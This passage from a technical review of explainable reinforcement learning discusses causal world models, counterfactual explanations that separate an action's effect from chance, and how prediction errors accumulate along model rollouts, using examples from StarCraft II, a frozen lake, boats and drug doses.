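Yu and colleagues' evidence that their model predicts well is indirect. It consists of learning curves for agents trained with the model in four environments. These agents' returns were very close to those of agents trained with two dense models, in which every input can affect every output. Training with the causal model was faster than training without a model in two environments and led to higher returns in a third, Build-Marine. In the fourth, a moon-landing game with continuous controls, returns were similar but learning was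 more stable. The simulated runs used for training lasted at most five steps, or ten in Build-Marine, so the curves are better evidence for chains of four steps, like the one about depots, than for long ones.

Accurate predictions would not show that the graph is right. Yu and colleagues prove that adding arrows to the graph, even false ones, never makes a well-trained model less accurate on average, so a model can predict the agent's usual experience very well even if its graph contains false arrows. They treat this result as a trade-off between a sparse graph, which is easier to read, and a dense one, which predicts better.

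### When the graph is wrong

Yu and colleagues show how a false arrow can produce a false explanation. In Build-Marine, they let every variable affect every other and relied on attention alone. When the agent built depots, the model gave game time a weight of about 0.78 for the number of depots, which led to the explanation that there would be four depots because the game time was 140. The agent had always built more depots as the game went on, and the model learned this habit as if it were a rule of the game. The graph from the independence tests had no arrow from game time to the number of depots.

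But that graph lacked an arrow from the number of workers to money, even though workers in StarCraft II collect the minerals that pay for everything else. The researchers conclude that the agent had not tried building more workers often enough to reveal the connection. A causal chain explaining why the agent builds a worker would therefore omit the main reason, which is the extra income. The researchers noticed the gap because they knew the game, but a user in an unfamiliar environment would have no reason to suspect one.

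In the moon-landing game, the tests found nothing that affects whether the lander comes to rest. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the policy giving too few opportunities to observe the causes. They add that resting is evidently not important to the policy, but this doesn't follow, because the game rewards coming to rest, and an agent could be pursuing that reward even if its recordings are too uniform to show what leads to resting.

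### Later causal models

*Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2024) addresses the time the tests take and the effect of false arrows on unfamiliar data. Its model sorts objects into classes supplied by the user, such as marines or monsters, and learns one set of arrows for each class. With 44 variables, it found the graph in about two seconds, while a competing method that uses the same independence test as the 2023 model took almost two hours.

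Another test compared the new causal model with a dense version that has every possible arrow, using average log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives more probability to what actually happens. In an environment with ten interacting blocks, the two versions scored 21.1 and 20.2 on new data of the familiar kind. When the runs began from unusual states, the causal version scored 15.6 and the dense one about −5,400, which means the dense model gave almost no probability to what actually happened. An explainer often needs predictions for such states, and this failure was almost impossible to foresee from the scores on familiar data.

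A causal graph alone did not prevent the problem. Another causal model that lacked the object classes scored about −4.2 million on the unusual states. The researchers conclude that both the graph and the knowledge about objects contributed. They tested the model's predictions and its use in planning, but not explanations based on it.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey that includes experiments, takes a simpler approach. It trains a network to predict the next state and scores each feature by how much a slight change in it alters the prediction. The survey reports a correlation of 0.994 as evidence of reliable counterfactual predictions, and feature scores that vary 82% less than random ones. But random scores are a weak baseline, and the correlation can be high because most of the state barely changes from one step to the next. A network that had learned the false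 link between game time and depots would also consistently give time a high score.

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) argue in *CausalXRL* that arrows that depend on the action are often obvious in games with many units. If some units can only attack, a viewer learns nothing new from an arrow between those units and the enemy's base. Zhang and colleagues instead look for effects between features that experts choose, such as the number of each type of unit. For each pair, a statistical model made of many small decision trees estimates how one feature changes when the other increases and the rest stay the same. The program draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign. With 14 features, this took 0.5 seconds, compared with 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for two standard algorithms based on independence tests. The researchers include game time as a feature during training because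 the model could otherwise treat things that happen at the same stage of a game as cause and effect.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the graphs match the agent's behaviour by using them to predict its actions. In a small strategy game, the graphs' predictions were right in 86.0% of cases, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. In CartPole, a simple balancing task, the tree was right more often, in 94.1% of cases compared with 91.4% for the graphs. The test covered only situations in which the graph had arrows leading to the action.

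These graphs reflect both the rules of the game and the players' behaviour. More barracks lead to more soldiers only if the agent then trains soldiers, so the arrow between the two could disappear under a different policy. The graphs are therefore a poor substitute for a transition function when a user asks about an action the agent would not take. Zhang and colleagues describe them as surrogates for the policy's behaviour, not as a record of the agent's internal reasoning.

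Eight experienced players of strategy games tested the causal graphs. Unlike the control group in the coffee study, players in the comparison condition saw another kind of explanation, which showed how much each feature contributed to the agent's choice. They could also look back at earlier states. Players predicted the agent's behaviour correctly in 4 of 8 cases in the comparison condition and in 8 of 8 with the causal graphs. The researchers call the study exploratory, and with so few answers the difference could be due to chance. One player was at first confused by two types of unit that each reduced the other's number. The experimenter had to explain that the agent was choosing between them, because resources spent on one were not available for the other.

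## Separating the effect of an action from chance

Suppose an unmeasured current carries a boat past its mooring, and the owner asks whether the boat would have reached it on a different heading. A world model can simulate the other heading, but each rollout samples a new current, which may be weaker or flow the other way. If the simulated boat arrives, the owner can't tell whether it did so because of the new heading or the new current.

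A thousand rollouts would show how often the other heading works across all the currents the boat might meet, but the owner asked about the current it did meet. This problem exists even when p(s'|s,a) is exactly right, and errors in the transition probabilities would add to it.

### A new rollout and a counterfactual

A strict counterfactual keeps the current that occurred. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes the standard way to compute one:

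1. Infer the hidden circumstances from what happened. If the boat ended up 3 metres north of where its heading normally takes it, the current probably pushed it about 3 metres north.
2. Change the action and nothing else.
3. Predict the outcome again under the inferred circumstances.

An ordinary rollout leaves out the first step. In the roadmap's example, changing the direction of a robot's grasp should change how the object moves, but not how heavy or slippery it is. If the object is also lighter in the second simulation, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of changing the grasp.

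With a simulator, an explainer can often reuse the random seed of the original run instead of inferring its chance events. But if the other action makes the program draw one extra random number, every later chance event can change. In the key-door grid, nothing is random and the state is complete, so a new rollout is the same as a counterfactual.

### Same probabilities, different answers

The first step requires knowing how hidden circumstances affect the outcome of each action, and transition probabilities don't provide this. Suppose half of all patients recover on a high dose of a drug, and half recover on a low dose. At least two mechanisms fit these numbers:

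- Half of the patients recover on either dose, and the other half on neither.
- Half of the patients recover only on the high dose, and the other half only on the low dose.

A patient took the high dose and did not recover. Under the first mechanism, the low dose would also have failed, but under the second it would have worked. More records can't show which mechanism is right, because each patient received only one dose. Even a perfect randomised trial couldn't, because the recovery rate would be 50% for both doses under either mechanism.

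Sometimes the probabilities do narrow the answer. If the high dose fails in 10% of patients and the low dose fails in 5%, the low dose can fail in at most half of the patients in whom the high dose fails. So for a patient in whom the high dose failed, the chance that the low dose would have worked is between 50% and 100%.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026), the source of the boat example, proves that training on recorded transitions can't identify counterfactuals in general, regardless of the amount of data or the size of the model. This holds even for models that generate outcomes from random numbers. Inferring the random number behind the observed outcome and reusing it with the other action may give the wrong counterfactual, because the same number need not represent the same circumstances under both actions.

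For example, let U be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome of the first action is U. The outcome of the second is U in one version of the environment and 1 − U in the other. In both versions, each action's outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every prediction is the same and no test on recorded transitions can tell the versions apart. But if the first action led to 0.9, the second would have led to 0.9 in one version and 0.1 in the other.

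### Choosing a mechanism by assumption

To produce an answer anyway, an explainer has to add an assumption. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, explain a disappointing episode by finding up to k actions that, if changed, would have led to the best average result in that episode. They assume that the environment picks the next state by the Gumbel-Max rule:

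S' = the state s with the highest value of log p(s|S,A) + U_s

Each possible next state gets its own random number U_s, and the counterfactual reuses numbers that are consistent with what happened. The outcome can then change only if the new action makes some other outcome more likely relative to the observed one, a property called counterfactual stability. In the first drug example, the two doses have equal recovery rates, so under this rule the low dose would have failed too. This excludes the second mechanism, even though there is no evidence against it.

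*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates a range for each counterfactual probability instead of committing to the Gumbel-Max rule. The range covers every mechanism compatible with the data and is widened to allow for transition probabilities estimated from limited data. The method still assumes stability and a related condition, because without them the range would often run from 0 to 1. It would therefore also exclude the second drug mechanism if the recovery rates were known exactly.

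They then look for the smallest number of action changes that would have achieved a chosen average result, even in the worst case within these ranges. In a grid where one run ended in a fire, changing one action avoided the fire in most counterfactual paths, but none of the paths reached the goal. With two changes, over 60% of the paths reached the goal.

In a frozen-lake task, the changes chosen by the new method had an average worst-case value of 34.6, almost the same as the 34.7 achieved with exact transition probabilities. Changes chosen under the Gumbel-Max rule scored −4.8. This measure favours the new method because the method optimises for the worst case. But the Gumbel-Max version also often underestimated how many actions had to change, so a user could wrongly conclude that one different decision would have saved the run.

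### Correcting a prediction with what happened

*Counterfactual World Models* proposes a simpler approach for physical systems. It uses joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which turn each image into a code and predict the next code instead of the pixels. If z' is the observed next code and μ(z,a) is the model's average prediction for action a, the counterfactual for another action b is

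z'(b) = z' + μ(z,b) − μ(z,a)

Suppose the model predicts that a boat will move 10 metres east if it heads east and 10 metres north if it heads north. The boat heads east and ends up 10 metres east and 3 metres north of where it started. The current caused the 3-metre drift, so we add it to the prediction for heading north, which gives a counterfactual position 13 metres north. The model's prediction alone would be 10 metres north, because it ignores the current. The correction needs only the two predictions and the recorded outcome, with no extra training.

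The separation is exact if the outcome is the sum of the action's effect and the hidden disturbance's effect. A uniform current meets this condition because it shifts the boat equally on every heading. Other currents nearly meet it over short periods, because the heading changes the current's effect only by changing the boat's position.

The paper measures the error with a ratio, ρ. It divides the correction's mean squared error, given perfect average predictions, by that of the best prediction that ignores the observed outcome. Below 1, the correction helps, and above 1 it does harm. For a sufficiently short transition of duration h,

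ρ ≤ (2Ch / (κσ − √2·Ch))²

C limits the effects that don't simply add up, σ is the spread of the disturbance, and κ measures how strongly the disturbance moves the outcome. If Ch is a tenth of κσ, ρ is at most about 5%. Halving the duration lowers this limit to about 1%. The paper also proves that, for short transitions, no method with the same information can guarantee a substantially smaller error across all systems of this kind.

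The model must also correctly predict what the other action changes. To do so, it needs recorded examples of that action. As with the hospital records, the choice of action must also not have depended on anything hidden from the model, such as a current that the skipper felt and steered against.

### Results on simulators

The correction was tested on image-based tasks in which random disturbances accounted for about half of the variation in the outcomes. On four simulators (a robot hand, a ball in a cup, a reaching robot arm and a container of liquid), it raised R², the share of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that the predictions explained, from 38–46% to 86–96% with the same world models.

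A predictor given the true simulator and its full state, but not what had happened, reached only 49–51%. This is the most direct evidence that a perfect transition function isn't enough. When the correction used outcomes from other disturbances, R² fell to between −15% and 6%, so the improvement came from the particular event.

The best results required a second network, trained on labelled images, that converts codes into physical quantities such as joint angles. Applying the correction directly to the codes gave 73–94%. An underwater vehicle needed sixteen times as much data as the other systems to reach 90–94%.

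The researchers also asked which command would have reached a goal in the event that had just occurred, which is close to what the boat's owner wants to know. The corrected model found such a command in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had access to the true simulator but not the outcome.

### Where the correction fails

Some disturbances change the effect of the command instead of adding to it. Suppose a worn motor delivers 80% of every command, so it moves a robot 8 centimetres when the command is 10. For a command of 5, it would move the robot 4 centimetres. A model of a normal motor predicts 5 centimetres, and the correction adds the error observed at the first command, which gives 5 + (8 − 10) = 3. In the robot-hand test with this type of fault, the corrected model's R² was about −12% after the conversion to physical quantities, compared with 41–42% for the uncorrected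 model. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average outcome.

Contact causes a similar problem. When a small disturbance determined whether a pusher touched a block, correcting the block's velocity gave R² values between −44% and 6%, even with perfect average predictions, while ignoring the outcome gave 20–39%. This seriously limits explanations of household robots, which constantly touch things.

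How well the correction works also depends on the form of the prediction. In raw pixels, ρ was 2.13 for the boat in a uniform current, because subtracting one average image and adding another leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy instead of moving the boat. A model like DIAMOND, which predicts pixels, would therefore need another network to convert its frames into positions or similar quantities before the correction was applied. The correction also makes little sense for events that either happen or don't. If a door opened after an action with a 60% chance of opening it, and another action has a 90% chance, the formula gives 1 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.3 for the other action, although the outcome can only be 0 or 1.

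For a current that varies from place to place, ρ was 0.08 when the smallest eddies were five boat lengths across and 0.49 when they were 1.25 boat lengths across. Recorded data can reveal some systems where the correction is unsafe, such as a motor whose results vary more after larger commands, but confirming that it is safe requires knowledge of how the disturbance acts, a simulator, or repeated trials while the same disturbance lasts.

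The correction covers a single transition. The paper leaves chains of several transitions to future work, so it doesn't yet offer a way to explain how an early decision led to a failure twenty steps later.

### Editing a recorded run

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains models to edit a recorded run instead of generating a new one. One version learns from pairs of runs with different actions but the same random events. Producing such pairs generally requires a simulator, which the explainer lacks.

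The other version needs only ordinary recordings. It uses a diffusion model, which generates frames by removing noise in steps, as DIAMOND does. The program runs these steps backwards to find the noise that would have produced the recorded frame, then generates a new frame from the same noise with a different action.

Kim and colleagues tested this version on Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over or ducks under obstacles. The obstacles appear at random whatever the dinosaur does, so a counterfactual should not change them. Measured by pixel error, the edited frames changed the obstacles by 2.34, compared with 9.57 for new predictions from an ordinary world model. Agents trained with the edited frames hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with the new predictions, though results varied widely between training runs.

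This game is an easy case because it is obvious which events the action can't affect. In the drug example, reusing the noise would produce an answer, but the training data wouldn't show whether it was right. Kim and colleagues prove that their learning method remains unbiased with exact counterfactuals from any mechanism that matches the transition probabilities, even if that mechanism is wrong, because learning depends on averages. An explanation of one patient's treatment depends on what would have happened to that patient, so the wrong mechanism could make it wrong.

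Both papers are about prediction and learning, and neither reports testing its counterfactuals as explanations for people. *Counterfactual World Models* mentions explanation only as a possible use. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that controlled user studies of counterfactuals in reinforcement learning exist, but the methods it describes change the state until the agent chooses another action. The studies therefore don't show whether people judge an agent more accurately when a comparison keeps the chance events fixed.

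### Which explanations need this step

An explanation of what would have happened in one past episode needs this step if chance or hidden circumstances affected the result. Examples include "the boat would have reached the mooring on the other heading" and "the patient would have recovered on the lower dose".

Importance scores based on averages don't require separating an action's effect from chance. HXP measures how likely an outcome is after each action, and Sakai's method measures how often the agent returns to a state. Ordinary rollouts are enough to estimate both if the model is accurate. Using the reverse world model to find a state where the agent would choose differently doesn't require this separation either, because the agent's choice depends on its policy.

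Averaging over all recorded episodes also removes the difference between counterfactuals and new rollouts. Lally and colleagues used this to check their method. In one grid, a policy's true average return was 333, which fell between their average counterfactual bounds of 249 and 387, computed from exact transition probabilities.

Averaging over failures alone doesn't remove it, because failures are more common when the hidden circumstances are bad. In the first drug example, the low dose works for half of patients overall, but it would have saved either none or all of the patients whom the high dose failed. So a developer who asks how many of last month's crashes another action would have prevented faces the same problem as the boat's owner.

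If nobody can justify an assumption about the mechanism, the roadmap recommends giving a range or showing how the answer depends on the assumption. The explainer can also make a claim that the transition probabilities support, such as "the low dose works for half of patients in this condition", without saying what the low dose would have done for this patient.

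## How model errors grow along a rollout and change the explanation

Even a claim about averages, such as "the low dose works for half of patients", is only as accurate as the probabilities behind it. A learned world model gets these probabilities slightly wrong, and each prediction in a rollout depends on the one before. The errors may cancel out, but they may also change which action the explanation presents as most important.

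### Where the errors come from

A model can be wrong because it was trained on too few recordings. If the recordings contain 100 attempts to move in one direction from a given square of the frozen lake, a model that counts outcomes will typically misjudge the 0.6 probability of moving as intended by about 0.05. Quadrupling the number of recorded attempts only halves this error.

More data doesn't help much if the network is too small or has the wrong form. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of model on the same randomly collected episodes. One, MoSim, predicts how fast the state is changing, as equations of motion do. It had by far the smallest error for a rotating object, but the largest for the video game Pong, where the state can change abruptly.

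Hidden state causes a different error. Suppose half the doors in a building are locked, and a robot can't tell which. A model without memory, trained on recordings in which the robot pushes each door once, learns that a push opens a door half the time. This is correct for the first push, but the model applies the same probability to every push. After three pushes on each door, it predicts that 87.5% of doors are open, when the real figure is still 50%.

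Some models average over random outcomes instead of sampling one. If the wind blows a drone to the left or right of a tree with equal probability, the average position is in the tree. A program that checks whether the drone has crashed would then report a crash in every rollout, although the real drone never hits the tree.

Feedback adds further error because a model's own predictions become its inputs during a rollout, and these may be unlike anything in its recordings. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* therefore warns that a model can be accurate at each step and still fail over a long horizon. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on predicting the flight of small drones, isolates this effect by comparing the error of a rollout with the error of the same model, at the same horizon, when it receives the true state at every step. If the rollout's error is larger, feedback is making the predictions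 worse.

Feeding a model's predictions back into it can also preserve a single mistake. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026), researchers inserted a false fact into the state of a text-based world model. The fact stayed in the rollout when the model used each prediction as input for the next. Its effect faded in a version that reasoned to the final state without feeding predicted states back in.

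### What the policy does with a distorted state

The policy can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose the agent in the key-door grid is carrying the key to the door, and the world model wrongly predicts that the agent no longer has it. Only one of the five features is wrong, but the policy, which works as it does in the real grid, sends the agent back to look for the key. The user sees the agent turn away from a door it could have opened, which the real agent would not do.

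A model error too small to notice can still change what the policy does. If a car's policy passes an obstacle on the left when the car is left of the centre line, and on the right otherwise, an error of 2 centimetres can send the simulated car round the wrong side. An explainer who tests the model by replaying recorded actions will miss this problem, because the policy isn't choosing actions from the predicted states.

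### A limit on the error

We can calculate the most a rollout's probabilities can differ from the true ones. One-step error is usually measured by total variation, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If the true probabilities of three outcomes are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the model's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total variation is 0.1.

Suppose the one-step error is at most ε for every state and action. The argument then goes as follows:

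1. Start the real environment and the model in the same state, with the same policy.
2. The two distributions of the next state overlap by at least 1 − ε. We can therefore pair their random outcomes so that the next states are identical with probability at least 1 − ε.
3. As long as the states are identical, the policy behaves identically in both.
4. Each transition therefore separates the two runs with probability at most ε, and n transitions separate them with probability at most nε.
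5. An event can happen in one run and not in the other only if they have separated.

For any event, this gives

|probability in the model − true probability| ≤ nε

*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) contains a bound of the same form for the distribution of states after a given number of steps.

An explanation often compares two such probabilities. Each can be wrong by up to nε in opposite directions, so their difference can be wrong by up to 2nε. The same bound applies to HXP, the importance score of Saulières and colleagues, which subtracts the average probability for the other actions. If each of those probabilities is wrong by at most nε, so is their average. With a one-step error of 0.01 and ten transitions, a score can be wrong by up to 0.2.

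### Two close scores on the frozen lake

Saulières and colleagues used their backward method to explain a twelve-action run on the frozen lake. For the predicate "the agent reaches the goal", the last four actions scored −0.001, 0.040, 0.012 and 0.114, so the method selected the last one. The method computed these scores with the exact transition function. A learned model would have to be very accurate to guarantee the same choice.

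By the researchers' definition, a score with a horizon of 4 involves five transitions, one for the action itself and four more under the policy. Each score can therefore be wrong by up to 2 × 5 × ε = 10ε. In the worst case, the highest score is 10ε too low and the second-highest is 10ε too high. Their order is certain only if

20ε < 0.114 − 0.040 = 0.074

which means that ε must be below about 0.0037. This is a new calculation from the published scores, not a result that Saulières and colleagues report.

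To meet this condition, the model would have to estimate the probability of moving in the intended direction at between about 0.596 and 0.604. A model that counts outcomes separately for each square and direction needs about 17,500 examples of each combination before its typical error is that small. The map has 53 squares from which the agent can move in four directions, so the total is about 3.7 million steps. A model that learns that the ice is equally slippery everywhere can pool its examples and needs only about 17,500 steps.

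The condition is less strict when one action scores far above the others. In a run where four drones had to spread out over four regions, the two highest scores that Saulières and colleagues calculated were 0.819 and 0.025. By the same reasoning, with six transitions per score, these two scores are certain to keep their order as long as ε is below about 0.033.

### Errors in the expected return

Some explanations compare expected returns instead of probabilities. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the expected reward after t transitions can be wrong by up to tε. Discounting these errors and adding them up gives

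γε + 2γ²ε + 3γ³ε + … = γε / (1 − γ)²

If the model's predicted rewards can also be wrong by up to ε_R, this adds at most ε_R / (1 − γ) to the error. The result is known as the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh on how agents explore.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter for the return. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the effect of transition errors grows with the square of this horizon, so they matter more than errors in the predicted rewards. If ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the return can be wrong by up to 0.9, when the highest possible return is 10. If γ is 0.99 instead, the limit is 99 out of a possible 100, so the lemma is almost uninformative.

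Lobel and Parr show that the lemma exaggerates the possible error. It assumes that each step can spoil another ε of the probability, even after the earlier steps have already spoiled most of it. The overlap between the two distributions actually falls by a factor of at most 1 − ε per step, so after t steps it is still at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. This leads to the limit

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

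With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and correct rewards, the limit is about 50 instead of 99. It can't be lowered without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches it. In their case, the agent stays in a rewarded state forever in the real environment, but in the model it leaves that state with probability ε at each step and never returns.

### Why the actual error may be smaller or larger

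In most environments, an agent can recover from errors more easily than in that example. If an agent on the lake slides one square to the left in the model but not in reality, the policy can steer it back to the same path a few steps later. The bound still treats the two runs as permanently separated, even if both reach the goal.

Errors that affect all actions equally can also cancel out. Suppose an action leads to the goal with probability 0.50 and its alternatives with an average probability of 0.386, which gives a score of 0.114. If the model underestimates all these probabilities by 5%, the score falls only to about 0.108. If every other score also falls by 5%, the ranking stays the same.

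Errors that depend on the action don't cancel. For example, a model trained on a skilled agent's runs may predict the results of the agent's own actions well but those of the alternatives badly. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* includes a second version of the simulation lemma, with one term for the model's error on the data and another for how much the policy under evaluation differs from the policy that collected the data. Forcing the agent to take an unusual action creates such a difference, so a small average error on the agent's recordings doesn't guarantee that ε is small for the user's question.

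Total variation is also a poor measure for models that predict exact positions. If a model places a ball one millimetre from where it really lands, the two outcomes don't overlap at all, so the total variation is 1. Here it makes more sense to measure the distance between the states. Let e be the largest error that the model adds in one step, and L the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states. After H steps, the error can be as large as

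e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

If L is 1, the error after 50 steps is at most 50e. If L is 0.9, nearby states move closer together at each step, and the error never exceeds 10e. If L is 1.1, the error can exceed 1,100e after 50 steps. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this kind of growth is why long rollouts can amplify small errors very quickly. The car that passes an obstacle on the wrong side is an extreme case, because two almost identical positions lead to very different later positions.

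### A simplified model tested against the exact one

To save computing time, Saulières and colleagues keep only the most likely outcome for the last one to four steps of each simulated future. This shortcut also shows how a crude model affects importance scores. On the lake, it turns the probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 into 1, 0 and 0, a one-step error of 0.4. Over four steps, nε is 1.6, so the bound doesn't rule out any score.

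The actual changes were much smaller. The table gives the scores for two runs, with the exact transition function and with the simplified one for the last four steps.

| Run and predicate | Transition function | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Action 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, "the agent is in a hole" | Exact | −0.323 | 0.315 | −0.262 | −0.294 | −0.119 |
| | Simplified | −0.400 | 0.467 | −0.467 | −0.333 | −0.067 |
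| Connect 4, "the agent has lost" | Exact | −0.053 | −0.082 | −0.046 | 0.234 | 0.256 |
| | Simplified | −0.167 | −0.067 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.393 |

On the lake, the second action remained the most important because its score was far above the others. In Connect 4, the scores of the last two actions differed by only 0.022, and the simplified function reversed their order. It also changed the sign of the third action's score, so the explanation would wrongly suggest that this action had made losing more likely.

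The researchers measured the overall agreement with a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − (distance between the two lists of scores) / (2√k)

where k is the number of actions. They averaged this over 1,000 five-action runs for each predicate. As the number of simplified steps increased from one to four, similarity fell from 0.992 to 0.954 on the lake and from 0.995 to 0.918 in Connect 4. The researchers consider these scores evidence of good quality, but the scale is forgiving. In the lake run above, an explanation that gave every action a score of 0 would have reached a similarity of 0.86. A similarity of 0.954 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.09 per action, and 0.918 to about 0.16. Errors of this size are harmless when one action stands out, but not when the scores are as close as 0.114 and 0.040.

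A learned model could do better than this simplified function, because a one-step error of 0.4 is large. But with the same one-step error, a learned model could do worse, because it may be wrong about exactly the actions that the agent rarely takes. The simplified function treats all actions alike and is always right about the most likely outcome.

### Drift in current world models

*SmallWorlds* provides some of the clearest measurements of drift. Li and colleagues gave each model 10 real steps, had it predict the next 90 from a given sequence of actions, and measured the mean squared error of the predicted states. The physical tasks in this test are deterministic and the models receive the complete state, so the errors cannot come from randomness or hidden information. The table shows some of the results, which are comparable only within a column.

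| Model | Spinning object | Circular motion | Rotating object | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state-space model from DreamerV3 | 341.6 | 0.823 | 0.084 | 1,094.9 |
| Transformer | 64.08 | 0.978 | 0.023 | 545.7 |
| MoSim | 0.632 | 0.0012 | 0.00000013 | 2,683.9 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 2.32 | 0.018 | 0.0012 | 332.8 |

For the spinning object, DreamerV3's model error was more than 500 times MoSim's, although both learned from the same data. An explainer therefore can't assume that a model that drifts little in one environment will drift little in another.

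Accuracy over a few steps didn't reliably predict accuracy over long rollouts either. MoSim's error was small at first but grew exponentially in longer rollouts. Li and colleagues attribute this to MoSim predicting each state only from the one before, which makes it hard to recover from a mistake. The other three models' errors increased less with the horizon. For the spinning object, errors even fell in longer rollouts, probably because the object eventually came to rest and became easy to predict. This is the favourable case in which the environment makes different states converge.

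In robotics, researchers often measure the effect of drift indirectly, by training policies on imagined rollouts of different lengths. *DRILL* (2026) reports such a test on LIBERO-Long, a set of long robot tasks. With WMPO, an existing method, the score fell from 67.4 with 20-step rollouts to 49.8 with 200-step rollouts. With one version of the paper's own method, it rose from 74.4 at 20 steps to 83.4 at 100, then fell to 78.6 at 200. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) also found that longer rollouts helped within the range it tested, possibly because they reached more successful outcomes for the policy to learn from.

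A policy can benefit from rollouts that are only roughly right, so these results don't mean that the longer rollouts were more accurate. The second paper also replayed recorded actions for 100 steps in three models. The models' images were similar in quality early on and differed only later, so a short test would have missed the differences.

Letting policies react to the model's predictions is a better test of the errors an explainer will face. In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five robot policies of different skill in two world models and in a simulator. The policies succeeded more often in both models than in the simulator. The researchers suspect that the models had partly overfitted to successful runs. Some of the difference could also come from the scoring, because a vision-language model judged whether the policies succeeded in the generated videos. Success rates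 in one of the models, CtrlWorld, still correlated strongly with those in the simulator.

A model that overestimates success can hide the importance of an action. Suppose the agent's action succeeds with probability 0.8 and the alternatives with an average of 0.3, so the action's importance score is the difference, 0.5. If the model estimates these probabilities as 0.95 and 0.7, the action still looks better than the alternatives, but its score falls to 0.25. A model can therefore be good enough for ranking policies and still make a decisive action look half as important as it is.

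### Good pictures and correct responses to actions

A video can look realistic and still show the wrong consequences of an action. Shang and colleagues combined 16 measures of video quality into one score for each model. This score correlated strongly with people's ratings (r = 0.825), less with how useful the generated data were for training robots (0.600), and only weakly with how well the models planned actions (0.360). The last two correlations are uncertain because the researchers tested only six models on those tasks.

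Individual models show the same gap. Wan 2.6, a commercial video model, had the highest image-quality score in *WorldArena*, 0.68, but scored only 0.12 for how closely the robot arm followed its true path. CtrlWorld scored 0.35 for image quality and 0.48 for the arm's path. The comparison is somewhat unfair because CtrlWorld receives the robot's actions, whereas Wan receives a written instruction. But an explainer needs a model that accepts exact actions, because an instruction such as "pick up the bottle" doesn't specify which of the agent's possible movements to simulate.

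In *DRILL*, WMPO's predicted images had a lower pixel error than those of the paper's own method, but the paper's method predicted progress on the task better. *MemoBench* (2026) found that measures of visual quality can't distinguish a model that keeps a scene consistent while the camera moves from one that avoids moving the camera.

Tests of how a model responds to actions also need careful design. *WorldArena* measures "action following" by giving a model different instructions for the same first frame and calculating how much the resulting videos differ. The text-controlled version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5 scored highest on this measure but second-lowest for carrying out the instructions, since its videos differed but often not in the ways instructed. *ForgeWM* (2026) warns that a program that infers the action from a video may give low marks to a correct movement because the images look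 unlike the real ones it was trained on. For keyboard controls, the paper instead checks whether opposite commands move the camera in opposite directions.

*UniAction* (2026) uses a test closer to what an explainer does. It keeps the first frame and the text prompt fixed, changes only the action, and measures whether the motion in the video matches the new action. The researchers generated 410 such videos, with changes such as reversing a force or turning the camera another way, and asked 100 people to rate a sample separately for action following and visual quality. *AnyWorld* (2026) also separates these qualities. In its test, Cosmos-Predict2.5 scored 0.765 for showing the right type of body and 0.170 for matching the specified actions. If a model largely ignores the action, it will predict much the same future for every alternative, so every action will seem unimportant.

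### When an inaccurate model is good enough

Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* that a model can produce useful explanations even without accurately learned transition probabilities.

In one example, a taxi drives away from a waiting passenger, although the user expected it to go straight to her. To explain the difference, the program changes one rule of the environment at a time, retrains the taxi's agent, and checks whether it now does what the user expected. The agent still drives away when it can pass through walls, but it goes straight to the passenger when it doesn't need fuel. The explanation is therefore that the taxi first had to refuel, which the user may not have known.

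Another possible change is to remove chance, so that each action has only one outcome. If the agent then behaves as expected, the user probably overlooked the risk of the other outcomes. The program doesn't need their exact probabilities. Suppose an agent on the frozen lake avoids a short path beside a hole whenever the risk of slipping in is above 5%. If the true risk is 30% and the model's estimate is 20%, the agent takes the detour at either risk, and the explanation is the same. But if the true risk is 6% and the model's estimate is 4%, the agent takes the short path in the model, and the program can't explain the detour.

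Finkelstein and colleagues tested the method in 12 environments. In three of them, including the frozen lake and the taxi problem, they first had to learn the transition probabilities. With their fastest search, the retrained agent matched the user's expectations in at least 84% of cases in each single-agent environment. This figure measures how often the program found a change that produced the expected behaviour, but not whether the explanations were correct. It also doesn't measure whether people understood them, since the "users" were programs with incomplete knowledge of the environment. The researchers didn't vary the accuracy of the learned probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show how much error the method tolerates.

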